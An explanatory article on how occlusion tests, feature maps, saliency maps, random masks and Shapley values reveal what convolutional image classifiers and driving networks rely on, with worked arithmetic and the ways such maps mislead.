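# Occlusion Tests and Feature Maps: Finding Out What Convolutional Vision and Driving Networks Rely On

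## What does it mean for a convolutional network to rely on something?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into an output by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, over it, layer after layer. The output may be a label such as "cat" or, in a car, a steering command or a planned path. The filters come from training, which adjusts them over many example images until the outputs come close to the desired ones. These networks became the main method for image recognition after one won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin in 2012. Newer designs have since replaced them in some uses.

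A network might label an image "cow" because of the animal or because of the grass around it, and you can't tell which from the label alone. Researchers use two kinds of method to investigate what mattered. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how much the output changes, while feature visualization makes pictures of the network's internal responses, called feature maps. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied both to image classifiers in 2013. The pictures are easy to over-read, mostly because "the network relies on this" can mean several things, and distinguishing those meanings first takes a little arithmetic.

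### From pixels to feature maps

A grey image is a grid of brightness values. Take a tiny one, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a filter of two by two numbers:

```
image        filter      feature map
0 0 1 1      -1  1       0 2 0
0 0 1 1      -1  1       0 2 0
0 0 1 1                  0 2 0
0 0 1 1
```

The filter starts in the top left corner. Each of its four numbers multiplies the pixel underneath, and the products add up to one entry of the result, here 0. One step to the right, the filter straddles the boundary between dark and bright, and the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. After one more step it covers only bright pixels, and the sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Repeating this at every position fills a three-by-three grid called the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. This filter responds to vertical edges with the dark side on the left, and its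 map shows where they are. The filter uses the same four numbers at every position, so such an edge produces the same response wherever it falls.

Dumoulin and Visin (2016) set out the arithmetic of real layers in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A layer applies many filters and so produces many feature maps, and a filter in a later layer sums over all the maps of the layer before. The stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. With no padding around the border, an input of width i, a filter of width k and a stride of s give a map of width ⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1, which is 3 in the example. At a stride of 2 the map shrinks to two by two, and every entry is 0 because the filter covers columns one and two, then three and four, and never spans the edge between columns two and three.

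After the sum, the network usually adds a learned constant and applies an activation function, commonly ReLU. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a teaching tool, defines ReLU as max(0, x), so positive values pass through and negative ones become 0. If the toy image were bright on the left instead, the middle sums would be −2 and ReLU would change them to 0. A zero in a feature map can therefore mean either no edge or an edge of the opposite kind. Many networks also pool, replacing each small block of activations with its largest value or its average.

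A second layer takes feature maps as its input, not pixels, so each of its activations depends on a block of first-layer activations, each of which depends on a block of pixels. The part of the image that can influence an activation is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width as 1 plus, for each layer with filter width k, (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Three layers of three-by-three filters give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels at stride 1 and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels at stride 2. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, so the pixels with any real effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. Early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to larger things, such as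 car headlights.

### From feature maps to a label or a steering command

The last layers condense the final feature maps into a list of numbers and compute a weighted sum of that list for each class, called the class score S. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

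Softmax makes every probability depend on every score. Suppose covering part of the picture lowers the dog score from 1 to −1 while the cat score stays at 2. The cat probability rises to 0.84, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to excite a chosen class. Anyone who claims that a region "matters for cat" has to specify whether it matters to the cat score or the cat probability.

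A steering network needs no softmax. Its last layer can output a single weighted sum as the steering command, as in NVIDIA's PilotNet, which steers from a camera image. Unlike a probability, which stays between 0 and 1, a steering value can shift left or right when part of the image is covered, and whether the shift matters depends on the road and the speed. One part of the image may also push the value left while another pushes it right, so covering both at once barely changes it.

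### Representing, depending, and what ought to matter

People who ask what a network "uses" may be asking what information its activations contain, what its output depends on, or what its output should depend on for its task. They often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Researchers usually test for the presence of information with a probe, a small separate classifier that they train to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the property is recoverable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In the language-model experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a probe could reliably recover a grammatical property even when the training data were designed to give the model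 no way to use that property for its task.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same gap in vision. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them, to count black shapes on a grid. They then ran it on pairs of images with different numbers of shapes, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could decode the total from the patches that held shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but swapping a single shape's activations changed the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment covered one synthetic task and 20 image pairs, but it shows that a probe's accuracy can either overstate or understate how much a network relies on particular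 activations.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In one version of the data, every training waterbird stood in front of water and every landbird in front of land. On test images that mixed birds and backgrounds freely, accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned features for recognising the bird, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining that one layer on a small set of images without the bias recovered most of the lost accuracy. Much less of the intended cue was recoverable when it was a small photograph of a car or truck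 and an easy handwritten digit predicted the label perfectly.

Narrowly defined, a network relies on some aspect of its input, for a particular output and set of images, if changing only that aspect changes the output.

The hard part is "keeping everything else fixed". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, which revisits the well-known claim that they are. Earlier experiments had shown networks images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and the networks mostly went with the texture. Burgert and colleagues objected that this measures which cue wins when the two conflict, not how much the network needs either one. They suppressed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only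 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the images into a fine grid of tiles and shuffling them. Humans kept 76% under the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%.

That is good evidence about local shape. The texture result is weaker than it looks, because by the team's own measurements this kind of smoothing filter left about half of the texture and removed a fifth of the shape. The 80% is therefore what remained after only part of the texture was removed.

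If either of two cues is enough for the network to give the right answer, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, and a tester who removes only that one will wrongly conclude that the network ignores it.

### Shortcuts, and why a test score cannot find them

Measurement can't settle what the output ought to depend on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In a piece of folklore, a tank detector learned the weather in its photographs. In a documented case, a pneumonia classifier picked up a metal token on chest X-rays. The token identified the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

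Developers usually check a network by its accuracy on images held back from training. They normally get those images by splitting one collection at random, so the test images share the training images' coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy set in which stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are always in the other two corners. The images can be classified by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules score equally well on test images from the same source. Only new images that break the coincidence, such as stars in the moons' corners, can distinguish the rules. The simple network in the demonstration had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned that rule, because its filters respond the same way everywhere, but nothing in its design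 rules out counting white pixels.

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives an example of a small convolutional network trained to separate cats from cars. These lecture notes were written mostly by an AI model, so the numbers serve as a classroom illustration. Every car picture in the training set had a white five-by-five square in the top left corner. On test pictures marked the same way, the network scored 98.0%, while a network trained on unmarked pictures scored 83.5%. On unmarked test pictures, the first network fell to 63.0%, while the second scored 86.5%. A developer who had only the marked test set would have chosen the network that does worse on unmarked pictures.

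Networks can also rely on traces that, unlike a white square, people cannot normally notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied several such traces, including JPEG compression settings. They randomly assigned one of 22 settings to each ImageNet class, then recompressed the training photographs to make versions in which the correlation between class and setting ranged from absent to complete. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs with the same correlation and fell on the original ones. Weaker correlations of this sort occur naturally. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to have been taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

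The remedy is a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes this for robots that act on a camera image and a spoken-style instruction. The robot's action should depend on the instruction and the relevant part of the scene, but a shortcut policy follows an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction. Unlike ordinary tests, which keep the training pairs of cue and instruction, the informative tests pair cues with instructions for other tasks and count how often the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training. Somebody must already suspect the cue to build such a test, so pictures of what a network responds to are attractive because they might suggest which cues to test.

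### Three kinds of picture

Feature maps are the most direct method, since the network already computes them and a program only has to draw them. They show where each filter responded, and so give information about what the network represents. As the bird experiment showed, what a network represents can be very different from what decides its output.

To motivate gradient saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues start with a class score S that is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of each weight gives that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but near any one image a weighted sum approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The map therefore shows |∂S/∂x| for every pixel x, taking the largest value across the three colour channels, and can be computed in one backward pass. Using the steering value as S gives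 a saliency map for steering, though the absolute value discards whether a pixel pushes the steering left or right.

The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and can be badly wrong about a large one. Suppose a score equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x), so that it rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the derivative is 0 and the saliency map is black there, yet setting x to 0 takes the score from 1 to 0. A saliency map can also be bright where the picture is empty. In Birchfield's example, the brightest point of the map lay in the marker's corner for 56% of the clean pictures, which had no marker. The map correctly showed that altering those pixels would have moved the score, but it would have misled a reader who took it as a picture of the evidence.

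Occlusion makes the large change and records the result. In Zeiler and Fergus's version, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, a grey patch covers one part of the image after another, and the map shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the patch. Of the three pictures, this comes closest to the definition of reliance, because it is made by changing the input and measuring the output. It also has the two difficulties in that definition, which are what to put in place of the covered pixels and whether anything else changed along with them. Occlusion also assumes that the cue is in a particular place. A compression trace runs through the whole photograph, so a patch that covers one corner leaves most of the trace visible.

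## How is an occlusion map made and read?

The tester first chooses one output number to watch, such as the score or the probability for "dog", and runs the network on the untouched image to get its value. Next, the tester covers a square patch in the top left corner with a fill-in, for instance plain grey, and runs the network again. The patch then moves along by one stride, and the cycle repeats until it has visited the whole image. If x is the image, f(x) the output number and r the region under the patch, each run gives

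D(r) = f(x) − f(x with region r covered)

A positive D(r) means that the output fell when the region disappeared, so the region supported it.

The simplest map has one cell for each patch position. When the stride is smaller than the patch, though, several patches cover each pixel. Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch programming framework, gives each pixel the average of D(r) over all the patches that covered it. Take a strip of five cells where the score is 0.9 but falls to 0.3 whenever something hides cell 3, and slide a patch two cells wide along it, one cell at a time:

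```
cells covered    1-2   2-3   3-4   4-5
D(r)             0     0.6   0.6   0

cell             1     2     3     4     5
average D(r)     0     0.3   0.6   0.3   0
```

Only cell 3 matters, but cells 2 and 4 get half its value because they shared a patch with it. A hot area on the map can therefore extend almost a full patch width beyond the cue on each side.

### Cost, stride and patch size

A patch slides over an image just as a filter does, so the formula for the width of a feature map also gives the number of patch positions across the image. A 224-by-224 image, a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8 give (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions across and 25 down. The occlusion map therefore takes 626 forward passes, one for each of the 625 positions and one for the uncovered image. A gradient saliency map needs one forward and one backward pass. Ten minutes of driving video at ten frames a second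 would take about 3.8 million passes for occlusion maps of every frame. No pass depends on another, so many can run at once. MONAI (2020), a toolkit for medical imaging, runs 128 covered images through the network at a time by default.

The stride sets most of the cost. For the same image and patch:

| Stride | Forward passes | Patches over a central pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49 | 1 |
| 16 | 169 | 4 |
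| 8 | 625 | 16 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 64 |
| 1 | 37,249 | 1,024 |

A smaller stride gives a smoother map, but the halo remains because the patch is the same width. Coverage is also uneven, since at a stride of 8 a corner pixel lies under only one patch and its value comes from a single measurement. According to the documentation of XAITK's *SlidingWindow*, another occlusion tool, coverage becomes uneven when the stride doesn't divide the patch width, and a stride wider than the patch leaves strips uncovered. In Captum, the last patch in a row can hang over the edge. With a stride of 10 in the example above, it would hide a strip only 24 pixels wide, and a smaller drop there might reflect only the smaller patch.

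Patch size changes what the map appears to show. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen tested this in *SAM* (2020) by placing a tennis ball on a black 224-by-224 image, once 19 pixels wide and once 84, and trying patches from 5 to 53 pixels. On the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps because enough of the ball always stayed visible. On the small ball, the hot area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball, because a 53-pixel patch completely hides a 19-pixel ball from 35 positions in each direction. Nobody knows in advance how large the decisive cue is, so one patch size can't be right for every image. Changing the patch width by just one pixel left the maps looking almost identical but shifted their scores for locating the object by about 10% of the average.

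Practitioners therefore compromise on patch size. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues compared patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a cat and judged 35 a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, tells users that a smaller patch picks out smaller details but can give noisier results. It is sensible to make maps with several patch sizes and trust the regions that persist across them.

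### Two opposite colour conventions

Suppose covering a dog's face lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, plotted the probability that remained at each patch position, so their map would show 0.2 at the face, in blue, and about 0.9 over the background. MONAI plots the drop in probability, so its map would show 0.7 at the face and about 0 over the background. The most important region is therefore the lowest point on the first map and the highest point on the second. Like MONAI, MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* function gives high positive values to regions that support the chosen output.

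Some maps also show whether covering a region raised or lowered the score. In the *Grad-CAM* paper's occlusion maps, blue marks places where covering lowered the cat score, and red marks places where covering raised it, perhaps because something there supported a rival class. A reader who assumes red means "important" would read such a map backwards. If the legend is missing, a patch of empty background can help identify what the map shows. Its value should be near zero if the map shows the drop in probability, and near the original probability if the map shows the probability after covering.

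### Three photographs under a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier located the object in a picture or just used the surroundings. The network had eight layers and was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They slid a grey square over three test photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also summed the activations in one feature map of layer 5, the last convolutional layer, choosing the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Occlusion works the same way on this sum, since f can be any value the network computes. They used a separate technique, which projects activations back to pixels, to see which pattern excited the chosen map.

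The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the map's activity fell and the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball in view.

The second photograph shows a car, and its correct label was "car wheel". The probability of that label was most sensitive to covering the wheel, so the network relied on the right object. Its strongest feature map, however, responded to the lettering on the bodywork, and anyone who looked only at that map would have concluded that the network relied on the lettering.

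The third photograph shows an Afghan hound among people. The strongest feature map responded to faces, but the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the square covered the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. As the square moved, ten different labels ranked first, including "mortarboard", "fur coat" and "ice lolly", so the prediction was evidently less certain for this picture.

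They concluded that the model was clearly localizing the objects. For these three pictures the evidence is direct, since hiding the object lowered the probability of its label. The surroundings could still have contributed, though, and three chosen photographs can't show how often the network behaves this way. The grey square itself may also have caused part of each drop, a problem covered in the next section.

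### Does the network match one dog's eye with another's?

The same paper used occlusion for a second test. Nothing in a convolutional network's design tells it that the left eye of one dog corresponds to the left eye of another, and Zeiler and Fergus checked whether training had produced such a correspondence anyway. They drew five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For image i they took the list of activations x_i in one layer, subtracted the list x̃_i from the covered version, and kept only the sign of each difference ε_i = x_i − x̃_i. They then compared every pair of images:

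Δ = Σ H(sign(ε_i), sign(ε_j)), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two lists disagree. A low Δ means that hiding the part pushed the activations in the same directions for different dogs. Their averaged results were:

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
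| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes score well below random parts of the dog. The result for the nose is less clear because its range overlaps with that of the random parts. By layer 7 the differences have almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers are distinguishing breeds.

Five dogs are a small sample, and position could explain some of the layer 5 result. That layer's feature maps still have a spatial layout, and in portraits taken from the front a left eye tends to fall in about the same place. Covering it would then alter the same area of the maps in every photograph, so the signs would tend to agree even if no filter responded to eyes. Random patches land in different places, so position would not produce the same agreement for them. In the version Zeiler and Fergus published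 at a conference in 2014, this part of the paper kept the three photographs but no longer included the dog-face test.

### From a label to a steering angle or a path

A steering network already outputs a single number, so the same procedure applies, but the sign of D(r) now gives a direction. Suppose positive angles mean left and the network commands 4 degrees. If covering the left lane marking changes the command to 1 degree, D(r) is +3, so the marking was shifting the command 3 degrees to the left. If covering a parked car changes the command to 6 degrees, D(r) is −2, so the parked car was shifting it 2 degrees to the right. The map needs a colour scale with a neutral middle and one colour for each direction, because on an ordinary dark-to-bright scale "bright" would mean "left" rather than "strong effect".

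Averaging over overlapping patches can cancel out their effects. A pixel that lies under one patch with +3 and another with −3 gets an average of 0, although both patches changed the steering. A second map that averages the absolute value of D(r) avoids this. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to brain recordings by setting a stretch of 50 samples to zero and moving it 25 samples at a time. It also combines absolute changes, which it uses to rank the electrodes.

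If the network plans a path, the output is a list of points p_1 to p_T where the car should be at successive moments. The natural measure is then the average distance between the original points and the points p′_t that the network plans with region r covered:

D(r) = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t − p′_t‖

If covering a cyclist moves four planned points by 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, D(r) is the average, 0.6 metres. D(r) can't be negative, and a swerve and a late stop can give the same value. To tell them apart, testers can split each shift into signed sideways and forward parts and map the two separately.

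Valois, Niinuma and Fukui measured distances for classifiers too, in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023). They compared the lists of numbers that enter the final classification layer, so they didn't have to choose a class. They ran 32 altered copies of each image, using changes such as rotation and colour shifts, with and without the region covered, and measured the distance between the two sets of results. The gain over plain occlusion was small. On average over three networks, the pixels their maps ranked highest could reproduce the original output with 23.1% of the image visible, against 25.1% for plain occlusion. Plain occlusion did slightly better on two other measures.

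### Random masks

Most variants of occlusion change either the shape of the covered region or how the measurements are combined. Covert, Lundberg and Lee sort 26 explanation methods along these lines in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). In their scheme, plain occlusion removes one region at a time and records how much the output drops, while RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many regions at once and records, for each pixel, the average output when that pixel is visible.

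Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start each mask as a grid of seven by seven cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset, which avoids sharp edges and keeps the cell borders from always falling in the same places. After running the network on N masked images, they compute for each pixel λ

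S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here M_i(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ under mask i, from 0 to 1; x ⊙ M_i is the masked image; and E[M] is the average visibility.

These values are read differently from D(r). In the five-cell strip, cell 3 would get 0.9, because the score is always 0.9 when cell 3 is visible. Every other cell would get 0.6, because cell 3 is hidden half the time. An irrelevant region on a RISE map therefore has a value well above zero, and only the differences within the map are informative.

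Random masks remove the need to guess one patch size, and they can hide two redundant cues at once, which a small patch cannot do when the cues are far apart. When a ResNet-50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. To compare methods, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels in each map's order of importance and measured the area under the falling probability curve, where lower is better. They also added pixels to a blurred image in the same order, where a higher area is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding 64-pixel patch with a stride of 8. Both measures are occlusion tests, so they share the weaknesses of the maps they are used to evaluate.

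RISE takes more computation than a sliding patch, and its maps are noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for ResNet-50, whereas their sliding patch needed 441 positions. Two runs with different random masks also give slightly different maps, and the backgrounds can be speckled, particularly when objects differ in size. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of methods for object detectors, still lists RISE's main advantage as needing no access to the inside of the network.

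### Patches that follow the picture

A square patch usually covers part of an object and part of its background. LIME, a method from 2016, instead divides the image into segments of similar pixels and hides random sets of them. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which segments are visible, and each segment's weight becomes its attribution. The regions follow visible outlines, so the map has no square halo, but it can't separate anything that the segmentation has merged. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's maps often changed when only the random seed changed. Changing the number of segments caused about 130 times as much variation in the insertion score as changing the seed.

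Segmentation also adds settings to tune. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared these methods on networks that play video games, and had to tune the scale, minimum size and smoothing of the segments. Plain occlusion needed only a patch size, a colour and a choice of whether to apply softmax to the output first.

Irregular random shapes are a compromise between squares and segments. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) replaced RISE's grid with random polygons. This improved the maps mainly when the masks consisted of a few large pieces or the picture held several objects of the same class. In other cases, the method needed at least 100 different polygon patterns per map to match RISE, and the time to generate the masks rose in proportion to the number of patterns.

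### Growing masks and averages over many images

When all images share a layout, a tester can cover the same part of every image to see how much a network relies on it. Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues did this in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021). A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant one into arcs around it, and their two networks had learned to spot such arcs in images centred on the nearer galaxy. They blanked out a ring five pixels wide at increasing distances from the centre. On simulated images of lenses, the networks' average confidence fell most, to about 75%, when the ring began 1.3 arcseconds out, which is where the arcs of a typical detectable lens lie. The drop didn't keep growing with the radius, as it should have if it were caused by the number of missing pixels, since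 larger rings cover more of them. Confidence in images without a lens didn't change at any radius.

They also covered the centre with a disc of growing size. One network's average score for simulated lenses fell from 0.85 with a disc of 0.9 arcseconds to 0.12 with one of 2 arcseconds. This test takes only a few dozen passes per image and gives a curve in physical units, but it works only for images with a common centre and doesn't show which side of a ring mattered.

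Occlusion maps can also be averaged across faces, because software can align them. Sáez Trigueros, Meng and Hartnett, in *Enhancing Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Recognition with Occlusion Maps* (2017), slid patches of three sizes over 1,000 aligned faces and marked each position where the network named the wrong person. Averaging the marks gave a map of error rates, brighter where a patch caused more mistakes. The centre of the face was among the brightest areas, which they suggest may be because it is visible even in photographs taken from an angle. They then used the map in training, covering the important regions more often so that the network would learn from the rest of the face. The map records only wrong answers, so it misses cases where a patch halves the network's confidence without changing the name.

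### Occlusion in video

If a patch covers the same square in every frame of a video, a moving object slides out from under it. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, made the patch follow the motion. They placed a grid of points on the first frame and moved each point from frame to frame using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture shifts. For each point, they covered a rectangle around it in every frame. They also joined each moving patch with the three others whose motion was most similar, so that one mask could hide a whole person.

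For a network that recognises actions in 16-frame clips, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.489 with moving patches and 0.424 with fixed blocks. Almost all of this gain came from following the motion, since single moving patches scored 0.482. The peak of the map also fell on or near the acting person more often with moving patches, with a hit rate of 0.682 against 0.522. Making one map took 0.73 seconds with 196 moving patches and 4.76 seconds with fixed blocks.

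To save more time, Uchiyama and colleagues used the gradient, multiplied by the change in the pixels, to estimate the network's score with each patch covered. This took only one forward and one backward pass for all the patches. It cut the time to 0.30 seconds but lowered the method's score to 0.428, close to that of the fixed blocks. The estimate assumes that covering a patch is a small change, so it can fail in the same way as a gradient saliency map. On two newer video networks, the shortcut did slightly better than the full method.

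The grid of points is placed only on the first frame, so in driving video no patch starts on a pedestrian who steps into view later. A patch also stops when its point leaves the picture. A tester would have to restart the grid every few frames, which would take more passes.

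## When does an occlusion map mislead?

A value on an occlusion map can be a poor measure of how much the network relies on whatever was under the patch, because the rest of the image stays visible and because the network also responds to the fill-in.

### Two lane lines

Suppose a network gives the score 0.9 to "car is in its lane" if at least one of the left and right lane lines is visible, and 0.2 if neither is. A patch over either line leaves the other visible, so the score stays at 0.9 and D(r) is 0. The map is blank, although covering both lines at once lowers the score by 0.7.

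Now suppose the network needs both lines and outputs 0.2 if either is missing. Covering either line alone lowers the output by 0.7. The two drops add up to 1.4, twice the drop from covering both lines at once.

| Visible lines | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Right only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Blank maps also occur with real networks. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed a zebra's head from one copy of a photograph of two zebras and parts of the body from two other copies. Five well-known networks still classified every copy as a zebra with almost unchanged confidence, with the largest fall being from 0.981 to 0.971. Using raw scores instead of softmax probabilities did not always reveal the missing parts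 either.

Gu and Tresp's fix is to show the network each patch alone, enlarged to fill the whole input, and to work out each patch's share from those scores. In the lane example, either line alone would score 0.9, so both would get credit. The method fails when the network needs both lines, because either one alone would score no better than empty road. It also assumes that the network recognises things at any size and position. Gu and Tresp warn against using it on images where the object always sits in the same place, such as centred handwritten digits. It is probably a bad fit for steering networks too, since the correct steering angle depends on where the lane line falls in the image.

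### Sharing out the drop with Shapley values

Taking a region out of the full picture and adding it to an empty one are two extremes. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory, averages over everything in between. Imagine uncovering the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score rises when region i appears. The average rise is its Shapley value:

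φ_i = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of regions, S is any set of regions without region i, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the score when only S is visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes plain occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses only one S, the set of all regions except i.

With two lane lines, a line's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score over the two orders in which the lines can be added. If either line is enough, the left one raises the score by 0.7 when added first and by 0 when added second, so its value is 0.35. If both are needed, the two amounts swap and the value is still 0.35. In both cases the two lines' values add up to 0.7, the score lost when both are hidden. This avoids the blank map that hiding one line at a time gives in the first case and the double counting it gives in the second.

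But the Shapley value is the same in both cases, so a tester can't use it to find out whether a line has a backup. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two models with identical outputs each get a Shapley value of 1/2, even though either could replace the other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that this happens because the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members. RISE, which uses random masks, has the same limitation. When each region is visible half the time, the lane lines stand out from the background by 0.175 whether the network needs one line or both.

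What separates the two cases is the interaction itself:

v(both) − v(left) − v(right) + v(neither)

This is −0.7 when either line is enough and +0.7 when both are needed. It takes only four runs per pair of regions, so it is practical if you already suspect a particular pair.

Finding unsuspected pairs takes a lot of computation because n regions have 2^n subsets. Exact Shapley values for 25 regions would take 33.5 million masked images, so researchers sample. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) used 5,000 samples per image, with each image cut into 250 segments. It also picked ten key regions per image while penalising synergy, the extra value that regions have in combination. Compared with taking the ten highest Shapley values, this lowered the chosen regions' total synergy by 89% on average and their total Shapley value by 27%. A list of the "most important" regions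 can therefore consist largely of regions whose importance depends on one another.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) proposes a different rule, the least core, for pictures that contain distracting objects. Roughly, this rule sets the shares so that no group of regions gets much less than the group scores on its own. It also gives each of the two lane lines 0.35 in both cases, so it doesn't identify backups either.

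A tester can also search for sets of regions directly. A grid of 49 separate patches has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples. Meaningful Perturbation avoids trying them all by using gradients to look for the smallest blurred area that brings the score close to zero. If either line is enough for the network, that area has to include both. If the network needs both lines, blurring one is enough, and the other then looks irrelevant. The search is also sensitive to its settings. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of search steps moved the insertion score of its maps 74 times as much as changing the random seed.

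### Cues that have no place

A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as night if its average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.35, and as day otherwise. If a night photograph averages 0.2, even a pure white patch raises the average only to about 0.216, wherever it is placed. The answer never changes and the map is blank, because the rest of the photograph is still dark enough for the network to classify it as night.

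If the score varies smoothly with brightness, an occlusion map may be worse than a blank one. Covering a patch with black then changes the score in proportion to the brightness it hides. Software that stretches the colour scale to fit the data will turn even tiny differences into a blurred copy of the photograph, in which bright areas such as headlights look important.

The way to fix this is to change the suspected property over the whole image and leave the objects alone, since no patch size will help. For example, the night photograph can be brightened until its average brightness matches a day one. This kind of test would have exposed the tank classifier of folklore, which had learned to detect the weather, and would also catch reliance on the compression traces described earlier. *Spectral Occlusion* (Schmeisser, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) likewise extends attribution beyond heat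 maps of places. As with other tests for shortcuts, somebody has to suspect a property before testing it this way.

### A grey square is also an object

A grey square has four straight edges, and the filters in the first layer respond to them as they do to any other edges. Few training photographs contain such a square, so the covered picture is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. The output for it may therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaves in normal use. The score can fall because the cue is gone or because the picture is strange, and D(r) does not distinguish between these causes.

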